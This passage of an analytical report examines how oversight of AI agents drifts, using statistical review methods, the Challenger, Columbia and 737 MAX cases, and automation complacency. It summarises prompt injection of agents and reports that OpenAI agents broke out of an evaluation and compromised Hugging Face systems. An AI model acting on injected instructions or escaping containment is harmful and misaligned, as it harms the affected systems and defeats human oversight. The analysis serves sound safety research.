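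These results still leave room for statistical evidence in most business uses of AI. A company that can accept one serious error per 1,000 orders needs about 3,000 clean orders, which the purchasing agent could supply in a month, but a company that can accept only one per ten million needs about 30 million. Testing can therefore justify wide authority over frequent, low-stakes, correctable actions long before it can justify any authority over rare catastrophic ones. Taneja and Weber go further and would not permit actions such as handling credentials or deleting repositories because of a clean record, however long, since good past behaviour doesn't make those actions reversible.

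### Extending operation step by step

If nobody can prove a system safe in advance, an organisation can still start small and expand as it learns. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give this common practice a mathematical basis in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They ask how much further a system can operate before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed level, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole life.

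Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a *prior*, which is what the assessors believe before they see the operating record, and updates it using that record. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the part they can justify and assume the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, they state a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault.

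Suppose a faulty system would have had probability $x$ of coming through the record so far without a mishap. The probability that it also survives a further period $k$ times as long is $x^{1+k}$. After a clean record, the chance of no mishap in that further period is at least the smallest value of

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

over all possible $x$. With $P = 0.92$ and $k = 5$, the worst value of $x$ is about 0.7, which describes a fault mild enough to have probably stayed hidden until now and serious enough to show up later. Even then, the chance of no mishap is 95%. Bishop and colleagues call the further period the *confidence horizon*. Their results for 95% confidence include the following:

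| Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed that no dangerous fault exists |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The last row supports Littlewood and Strigini's point. To make a prediction over a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessors must have nearly all the confidence they want before they consider the record. Over short periods, the record provides much more of that confidence.

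The horizon is an amount of operation, so it covers less calendar time when use grows. With 92% prior confidence, 300 clean orders support another 1,500, which take five months at 300 orders a month and two weeks at 3,000. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect in fleets of driverless vehicles. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a horizon of five times the past operation lasts about 1.45 times the elapsed calendar time. In one of their examples, a fourfold increase in production cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and it takes three more years of clean operation to recover. A review panel could choose a rate of growth that never takes the horizon below the time until the next review.

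The argument needs strong assumptions. The system and the way people use it must stay the same, or the assessors must show that the changes did no harm. Past and future tasks must come from the same mix. No mishaps can have occurred, because in this model a single one removes all the accumulated confidence. Someone must also justify the prior probability that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial prior is plausible for a very simple safety monitor but generally not for complex control software that depends on machine learning. They also sketch a version of the argument for systems whose failure rate is very low but not zero. That version works over short periods and needs further evidence after that.

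Prior evidence can still greatly reduce the testing needed. A standard analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough for assessors who were already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver. But 69 million miles is still a lot of driving, and few people could defend such a prior.

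In boundary reviews, the scheme supports more of the same work much better than new kinds of work. A panel could use it to let the purchasing agent place more orders under $500. Raising the limit would change the mix of orders, so the panel would have to show separately that the larger ones are no riskier.

### How reviews add errors of their own

So far the uncertainty has concerned the agent. The panel also makes mistakes, and it gets a new chance to make one every month. Suppose the agent doesn't deserve a higher limit at any of twelve reviews, each review has a 5% chance of raising it anyway, the mistakes are independent and nobody reverses them. The probability of at least one wrong widening during the year is

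$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

A panel that is right 95% of the time has nearly an even chance of being wrong at least once in twelve reviews. The expected number of wrong widenings is $12 \times 0.05 = 0.6$. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a summary that leaves out overpriced orders, this number stays the same but the mistakes cluster. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance of a year without mistakes and a 5% chance of twelve wrong widenings in a row, which would raise the limit to $7,276.

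The same arithmetic applies across permissions as well as over time. According to Taneja and Weber, an operator who lets an agent earn 100 separate permissions, each with a 5% chance of a wrong decision, should expect about five mistakes and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Their method doesn't correct for this.

Reversals would help, but only if they are about as easy as raises. A simple up-and-down model shows what happens otherwise. The panel raises the limit by 25% after a month with no complaints and cuts it by 20% after a month with three or more. In other months it leaves the limit alone. A cut of 20% exactly cancels a raise of 25%. The agent never gets better or worse. It causes one complaint a month on average, and the actual number varies by chance, following the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for counts of rare, independent events. The probabilities of a raise and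 a cut are then

$$P(\text{raise}) = e^{-1} \approx 0.37, \qquad P(\text{cut}) = 1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.08$$

The panel is responding only to noise, because the agent is the same in a month with no complaints as in a month with three. Yet raises outnumber cuts by more than four to one. The limit rises by about 3.5 steps a year on average, which takes it from $500 to roughly $1,080 after one year and $23,500 after five. After twelve reviews, it has a 92% chance of being higher than it was at the start and a 3% chance of being lower. Each raise looks reasonable at the time because there were no complaints that month. The finance director's $2,000 ceiling would stop the drift, but the limit would then be at or near the ceiling most of the time.

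Under this rule, the limit drifts upwards for an agent with fewer than about 1.6 complaints a month and downwards for one with more. If larger orders cause more complaints, the limit will settle near the point where complaints reach that rate, and the panel will have a crude but working control. The limit will keep rising indefinitely only if complaints stay flat as it rises. This is quite possible when the complaints concern late deliveries and the growing danger is overpayment.

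Chance alone can also move a limit a long way. If raises and cuts each had a 20% probability, the limit would have no tendency to rise, but after five years it would typically be about triple or a third of its starting value. A single company whose limit has tripled is therefore weak evidence of a ratchet. Limits from many companies would be better evidence, since unbiased panels should produce falls as well as rises.

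### Steps too small to detect

A panel can also go wrong by comparing each change only with the one before. Suppose every widening increases the share of bad orders by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%, then to 1.21%, and so on. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step with a standard 5% test, the panel would need to check nearly 130,000 orders before the change and as many after it. At 3,000 orders a month, that takes more than three and a half years on each side. The panel will nearly always conclude, with support from its data, that the latest change made no measurable difference.

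After twelve such steps, the share of bad orders is about 3.1%. The panel would need about 550 orders from each period to detect the difference from the original 1%. The number of orders required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a change too small to detect from one month to the next can be obvious after a year. To detect it, the panel only has to keep the first year's data and compare later orders with it.

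Medical statisticians call this problem *bio-creep*. Regulators may approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, the small permitted losses can add up to a drug that is clearly worse than the original. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen when a manufacturer keeps updating diagnostic software. They note that the danger is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to release.

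In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed 200 successive versions of its software. Each was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. The approval policy tolerated a loss of up to five points. Under a policy that compared each proposal with the last approved version, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell from 78.7% to 71.9% after only about nine approved updates. Under a policy that required each proposal to be acceptable against every version approved so far, both measures stayed near 78%.

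Feng and colleagues built the gradual decline into this simulation, so it shows that bio-creep can happen but not how often. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately declined and improved. There, the policy that compared each proposed version with the last one did slightly better than the stricter policies. Comparing only with the original version did worse, because the original had become easy to beat.

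### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

A panel that reviews a growing record every month can raise the limit the first time the results look good. Standard tests don't allow for this. They use a *p-value*, the probability of seeing results at least this favourable if the agent were unacceptable. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the p-value is valid only if the testers fix the sample size in advance, so checking results along the way and stopping when they are favourable invalidates the test.

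Taneja and Weber's rule, at a tolerance of 5%, requires 59 clean approvals in a row, and any rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average to complete such a run, and they present this as the burden on the operator. But an agent with that failure rate, which the rule is supposed to exclude, will eventually pass. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time passes after about 5,000 approvals on average, which is less than two months of work at 3,000 orders a month. A run of 59 clean approvals is good evidence if it comes on the first attempt, but much weaker evidence if the agent can keep trying.

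Methods of *anytime-valid inference* solve this problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes them as measures of evidence that remain valid whenever and for whatever reason someone stops collecting data. They are easiest to understand as a bet, an interpretation that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) also uses. A bettor starts with $1 and wagers on every order against the claim that at least 1% of the agent's orders contain a serious error. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 1%, and unfavourable to the bettor if it is higher. If the bettor becomes rich anyway, that is evidence that the claim is false.

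By Ville's inequality, set out in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the probability that the bettor's fortune ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$ if the claim is true. This bound holds however often the panel checks the fortune, whether every month, every day or after every order. If the panel raises the limit only when the fortune reaches $20, the chance that it ever raises the limit for an agent with an error rate of 1% or more is at most 5%.

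The size of the bets determines the delay. Three ways of betting on the purchasing agent compare as follows:

| Stake on each order | Fortune after a clean order | Fortune after a serious error | Clean orders needed with no error | Clean orders needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | × 1.0101 | × 0 | 299 | Never enough |
| 99% | × 1.01 | × 0.01 | 302 | 764 |
| 49.5% | × 1.005 | × 0.505 | 601 | 738 |

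The bettor who stakes everything needs 299 clean orders, the same number as under the rule of three, and loses everything at the first error. Smaller stakes leave room for an error but double the wait if there is none. The company has to choose the stakes before it sees the results, and should base them on how many errors it expects from an acceptable agent. Checking the record repeatedly requires almost no extra evidence if the record is perfect, but it requires more in the usual case, where the agent is good but makes occasional mistakes.

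In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to the chance that the next task produces a kind of failure nobody has seen. They focus on new kinds because developers can often fix or plan for a kind of failure once they have seen it. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 3,000 orders contain six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next order brings a new kind is about 0.2%.

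That estimate is for a sample of fixed size. Li and colleagues' method updates an upper bound after every test and lets the developer stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold. On a set of records from real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks, and tighter even than an uncorrected one valid for only a single look. Testing continues for some time after the true risk has fallen below the threshold, because evidence takes time to accumulate. Li and colleagues prove that no method can shorten this delay by more than a constant factor in the long run. The bound doesn't measure how harmful an unseen failure would be, and it doesn't cover known failures whose fixes don't work.

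Delaying good updates lowers performance in the meantime. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer who retrained the software on a growing body of data, so that the updates mostly improved it. Approving every update immediately gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the whole period. Policies that limited the rate of bad approvals averaged 82.5% because patients waited longer for better versions, although the final versions were almost equally good. These policies limit errors only within a moving window of time. Feng and colleagues found that limiting errors indefinitely would sacrifice too much performance, and suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

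Changing conditions are harder to deal with than repeated reviews. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the ranking of the versions kept changing, a policy designed to limit bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original version would have given 77.3%. The policy had approved updates that looked better when tested but were worse on average.

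## Normalization of deviance in engineering reviews

Some of the best-documented cases of reviewers accepting more and more risk come from spaceflight and aviation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although its engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan called the process behind the launch the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal.

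Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026). She rejected the more obvious explanation that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first. "Deviance" here means distance from an engineering standard, and people can move far from a standard while holding every meeting and signing every form that the rules require. If so, adding more rules is unlikely to be enough.

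Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later studies of organisational failure:

- *Production pressure.* Safety checks start to look like delays, and anyone who wants to stop has to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- *False assurance from past success.* People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy.* The division of labour and the chain of reports keep information from the people who decide, even if nobody is hiding it.
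- *Weakening independence of oversight.* Overseers grow closer to the people they oversee, until trust replaces checking.

The purchasing company could easily have all four. Staff complain about waiting for approvals, and months go by without a scandal. A warehouse clerk who notices high prices never speaks to the panel. One of the panel's three members maintains the agent whose limit is under review.

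### The Challenger O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments from the contractor Morton Thiokol. Every joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it as a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. Before each launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, passed information up to headquarters through *flight readiness reviews*.

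The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident followed the O-rings through these reviews in *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to its report. Gas had eroded a primary ring on 12 of the 24 earlier flights:

| Flight | Launch | Deepest erosion (inches) | Treatment at later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | November 1981 | 0.053 | No mention until March 1984 |
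| 10 | February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 11 | April 1984 | 0.034 | Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review |
| 12 | August 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 15 | January 1985 | 0.038 | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | April 1985 | 0.068 | No mention at any review |
| 17 | April 1985 | 0.171 | "Closed" |
| 18 | June 1985 | 0.023 | No mention at any review |
| 20 | August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
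| 22 | October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | November 1985 | 0.039 | Headquarters heard of no anomalies |
| 24 | January 1986 | 0.011 | Headquarters heard of no anomalies |

The O-ring damage varied from flight to flight, but the standard for accepting it only loosened. At first, no erosion was acceptable. After flight 10, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at high pressure. On that basis, NASA accepted future erosion, with a margin of about 5%.

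The calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal, but on flight 17 one never did. Gas eroded 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and for the first time eroded the secondary ring as well. Thiokol discovered this only in late June 1985, after flight 18 had flown. A week later, those at the headquarters review were told that the problem was closed.

The proposed fix was a stronger leak check. Engineers had tested the nozzle joint at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure that the joint's insulating putty could hold even if the ring was faulty. Testing at 200 would expose a faulty ring, but it would also blow more holes in the putty, and hot gas came through those holes. The nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50, on 56% after it rose to 100 and on 88% after it rose to 200. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission they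 had known that the test could contribute to erosion.

NASA waived both of the formal safeguards that could have forced a redesign. Its rules required critical systems to have a backup. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, and removed the joint's "redundant" classification. Headquarters approved a waiver about a week before the next launch, and managers kept relying on the secondary ring.

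The other barrier was a *launch constraint*, which marks a problem that engineers must resolve or explain before the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed one after the damage to flight 17 and then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint obliged him to check whether the latest damage was within past experience. Under that test, every damaged ring that survived made the next one easier to accept. Reviewers make the same error when they compare each software update only with the last approved version.

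Rule-following only partly explains what happened before Challenger's launch. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it didn't. In December 1985, Marshall also asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had requested closure of a problem his team was still trying to fix, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the constraint from coming up at Challenger's review.

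The handling of evidence about cold weather shows structural secrecy. Flight 15 launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past rings in several joints. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made this more likely. An 18-page analysis went to a mid-level review, but by the headquarters review it had shrunk to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

On the night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineers argued for a delay. The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damage, but they left out the undamaged flights. Gas or heat had affected the O-rings in the joints between booster segments, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with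 damage would include all four of the coldest would have been under 1%. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Silent Safety Program*.

Some people never accepted the damage as normal. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill people, and a colleague began a report that October with the word "HELP!" Normalization therefore describes what the reviews accepted rather than what everyone in the organisation knew, and a review panel can gradually accept more risk while its own engineers are alarmed.

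### Why survival was not success

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Commission and wrote his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, to its report. In it, he objected to counting the earlier flights as successes. The rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. The erosion had not yet caused a catastrophe, but that did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe, just as surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort before the second.

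NASA officials had drawn the opposite conclusion. Erosion had gone about a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers intended no cracks. Some of the data points behind the mathematical model of erosion lay at twice the fitted curve, so erosion to double the predicted depth would not have been surprising.

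The record was not clean, so the problem goes beyond the statistical weakness of a short clean record. Suppose the purchasing agent orders the same printer twice and a supplier happens to call about it. A panel following NASA's reasoning would note that the company lost nothing. Feynman would not raise the agent's limit until someone had found out why it ordered two printers.

NASA made a similar mistake with foam. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but insulating foam regularly broke off the external fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the missions with usable images. NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster, and managers decided not to classify it as an in-flight anomaly. Two launches later, foam from the same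 area of the tank hit Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts.

### The 737 MAX and its growing software

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to an AI agent, because an automated system gained authority during development. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

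The main account of how MCAS grew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airliners don't normally meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at those speeds too.

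Boeing tested the new version. It told the House Committee that it had informed regulators of the wider range many times. It also said that staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, had watched the expanded system in flight tests. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speeds. On the day Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed.

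Two weaknesses of the earlier version also remained. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, although a Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether this made it vulnerable to a single failure. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents but never shared it with the FAA. After the crashes, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, expressed concern that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed.

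Boeing had already built a narrower version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the airliner's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft that March. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers on features that needed special attention, none specifically about MCAS. The agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

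JATR (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, asked whether poor communication had helped hide the consequences of MCAS changing from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information the agency had received but no "noncompliances".

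The 737 MAX is a strong example of reviewers following the rules and missing an expansion of a system's authority, but it is a weaker example of Vaughan's theory. Normalization requires a series of departures that do no visible harm, whereas MCAS gained most of its authority in a single redesign, before the aircraft had carried a passenger. Some of Boeing's conduct also looks calculated. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The House Committee found it hard to say whether Boeing's later silence about MCAS was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

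The 737 MAX's history also shows that narrowing a system's authority can be much harder than widening it. MCAS's wider authority was approved in one meeting. Boeing started work on an MCAS software update after the first crash, but the FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash, nearly five months later.

### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show all four mechanisms at once. Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. False assurance comes from treating good benchmark scores and incident-free releases as proof of safety, so each generation of models is held to a lower standard than the last. Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives, which produces structural secrecy. Developers also write, carry out and enforce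 the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

The comparison with Boeing is the most convincing, because the arrangement is public and does not depend on anyone's state of mind. But "erosion" may be the wrong word for it, since Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight can't erode before it exists. Their evidence for production pressure is weaker. They claim that people who argue for caution now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before today's AI products existed. For structural secrecy, they rely partly on researchers who left AI companies and criticised them publicly. Those accounts are valuable, but they probably underrepresent employees who were satisfied.

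Barkett and colleagues say that the conditions they identify are equally consistent with normalization and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI developers are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were. To distinguish the two explanations, they suggest checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or loosen the wording after moves by competitors, which would point to normalization.

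*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length a narrower argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. Models don't reliably ignore such instructions, but according to Rehberger, vendors still let agents take consequential actions based on untrusted content. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

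This fits Vaughan's theory well, since there is a known flaw, a practice that ignores it and a growing record without disaster. It is worse than the O-ring case in one respect, because engineers could recover a booster and measure the erosion, but an agent that nobody has attacked has no damage to measure. Attackers also choose when and how to strike, so the next test may be nothing like the last. Rehberger does not measure how often companies have removed a safeguard because no disaster had occurred, as opposed to removing it after improving the agent's defences.

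In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite this as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The incident shows that containment can fail, but whether normalization caused the failure depends on what reviewers had seen and accepted beforehand.

### The problem with studying disasters

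Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX are famous because they ended in disaster. Investigators then searched the files for warnings and found them. Files at organisations that never had a disaster might contain just as many warnings.

Disaster inquiries can show how many organisations with disasters had drifting standards, but not how many of the others did. Both figures are needed to tell whether drift predicts disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that investigators find drifting standards at 9 of the 10. If half of the other 990 had also drifted, the risk of disaster was 1.8% for organisations that drifted and 0.2% for those that didn't, so drift was a serious warning sign. If 90% of the other 990 had drifted, the risk was 1% for both groups, so drift was no help in predicting disaster.

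Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases, which also include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for the quality of their records. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. The objection therefore weakens any claim that AI developers are heading for a catastrophe because they resemble NASA in 1985. It weakens Rehberger's main point less, because he describes a current practice and a known flaw that exists whether or not it has caused a disaster. His warning about where the practice leads, however, does depend on the Challenger analogy.

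Feynman partly remedies this, because he also examined parts of the shuttle that had not failed. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found that NASA had loosened its standards for them too. The original rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks. Some of those involved then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Under that definition, the cracks would be a maintenance problem and no engine had ever failed.

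By contrast, Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious. The group had found only about six errors during all the programming and later changes. Managers had nevertheless begun to suggest that so much testing was unnecessary.

The engines give some support to the claim that reviewers loosen standards beyond what the evidence justifies, but none to the claim that such loosening leads to disaster, since it happened there without one. The software suggests that drift is avoidable even in an agency under heavy schedule pressure, and that independent testers may be part of the reason. But these comparisons rest on one observer's view of three systems in one agency, and the software differed from the rockets in many other ways.

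### Experiments on reviewers

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who sees which sequence of events. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory studies in which participants monitored other people's work. In the basic task, participants approved or rejected estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The estimates rose gradually over many rounds for some participants and jumped for others. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had risen gradually. Gino and Bazerman attribute at least part of the effect to a failure to notice slow change.

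The task resembles a boundary review because the same person judges a series of similar proposals. The result suggests that, besides finding small raises awkward to oppose, the purchasing panel may not notice how far those raises have moved the limit. But counting pennies has low stakes, and the participants had no written standard or original safety case to consult. A panel that has such a document and consults it might do better.

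Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the other half of the theory, that people read near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In a further task, they decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who didn't.

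In the rover study, a slightly bolder choice may be reasonable, because earlier survival is some evidence of safety, though weak. The ratings of the manager are harder to defend, since only luck separated the near miss from the failure. A purchasing panel would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by whether the company lost money.

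## Automation creep: when practice moves before the review

An agent's boundary can also widen without a review. Suppose the purchasing company still requires a manager to approve every order above $500. In January she opens each one and compares the quotes. By June, after approving hundreds of sound orders, she approves the whole queue on Friday afternoons without opening any of them. The written limit is still $500, but in effect the agent now decides on the larger orders too. In *automation creep*, an agent's authority grows through everyday practice without anyone deciding to extend it.

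### How less checking improves the record

People have little reason to check an agent that is usually right, so they check it less, which researchers call *automation complacency*, and they find fewer errors as a result. The panel takes the lower count as evidence that the agent has improved and raises the limit. People then check even fewer orders, and those who used to check them get out of practice.

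The number of errors in the panel's summary depends on the share of orders that are bad ($p$), the share that someone checks ($c$) and the chance that a check catches a bad order ($d$).

$$\text{recorded error rate} = p \times c \times d$$

Suppose the agent places 3,000 orders a month and 1% of them are always bad. The checking changes as follows (the figures are invented):

| | January | June |
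|---|---|---|
| Bad orders | 30 | 30 |
| Share of orders checked | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a check catches a bad order | 75% | 50% |
| Errors in the summary | 18 | 6 |
| Errors nobody notices | 12 | 24 |

The summary shows errors falling by two-thirds, although the agent is no better and twice as many bad orders go undetected. The panel could partly correct for this by counting errors per checked order. The rate would still appear to improve, from 0.75% in January to 0.5% in June, because the checks have become less careful. To measure how careful they are, the panel would need orders with known faults.

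Checking less is sensible if the agent really has improved, but the summary looks the same whether the agent has improved or the manager has become less attentive. An expensive mistake that comes to light by itself slows the loop, because people then check more carefully for a while. The loop therefore goes furthest where errors go unnoticed, as overpayments usually do.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea that automation erodes skill to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

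### Rasmussen's model of drifting work

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, explains why everyday practice tends to move towards the limit of what is safe. Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Past one edge the organisation loses too much money, past another the staff have more work than they can manage, and past the third the work is no longer safe. People vary their methods all the time, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, but two pressures give this variation a direction. Managers push the work away from the cost edge, and staff look for easier ways to do it, which moves it away from the workload edge. Both pressures move the work towards the safety edge, although nobody involved wants more risk.

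Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but people may not know where the safety edge is until they cross it. Rasmussen thought several layers of protection make this worse, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others hold. The purchasing manager may skim orders because finance audits the accounts, while finance may cut back its audits because a manager approves every large order.

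Approval requests fit the model well. Each one takes someone's time and interrupts other work, but only occasionally stops a bad order from going out. The model predicts the direction of drift, but not its speed or how close practice is to the safety edge. A better agent also moves that edge outwards, so a practice that was reckless with last year's agent may be fine now. Evidence that people check less therefore doesn't by itself show that they check too little.

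### Experiments on complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people monitor a reliable system in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand at the same time, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. If the automation missed a fault, participants were supposed to notice and step in. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

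Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of the faults it missed. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught nearly all of these faults. They could see them, but their attention was elsewhere when they had other tasks. This is awkward for companies because they want agents to perform consistently, and the people who approve an agent's actions usually have other work to do.

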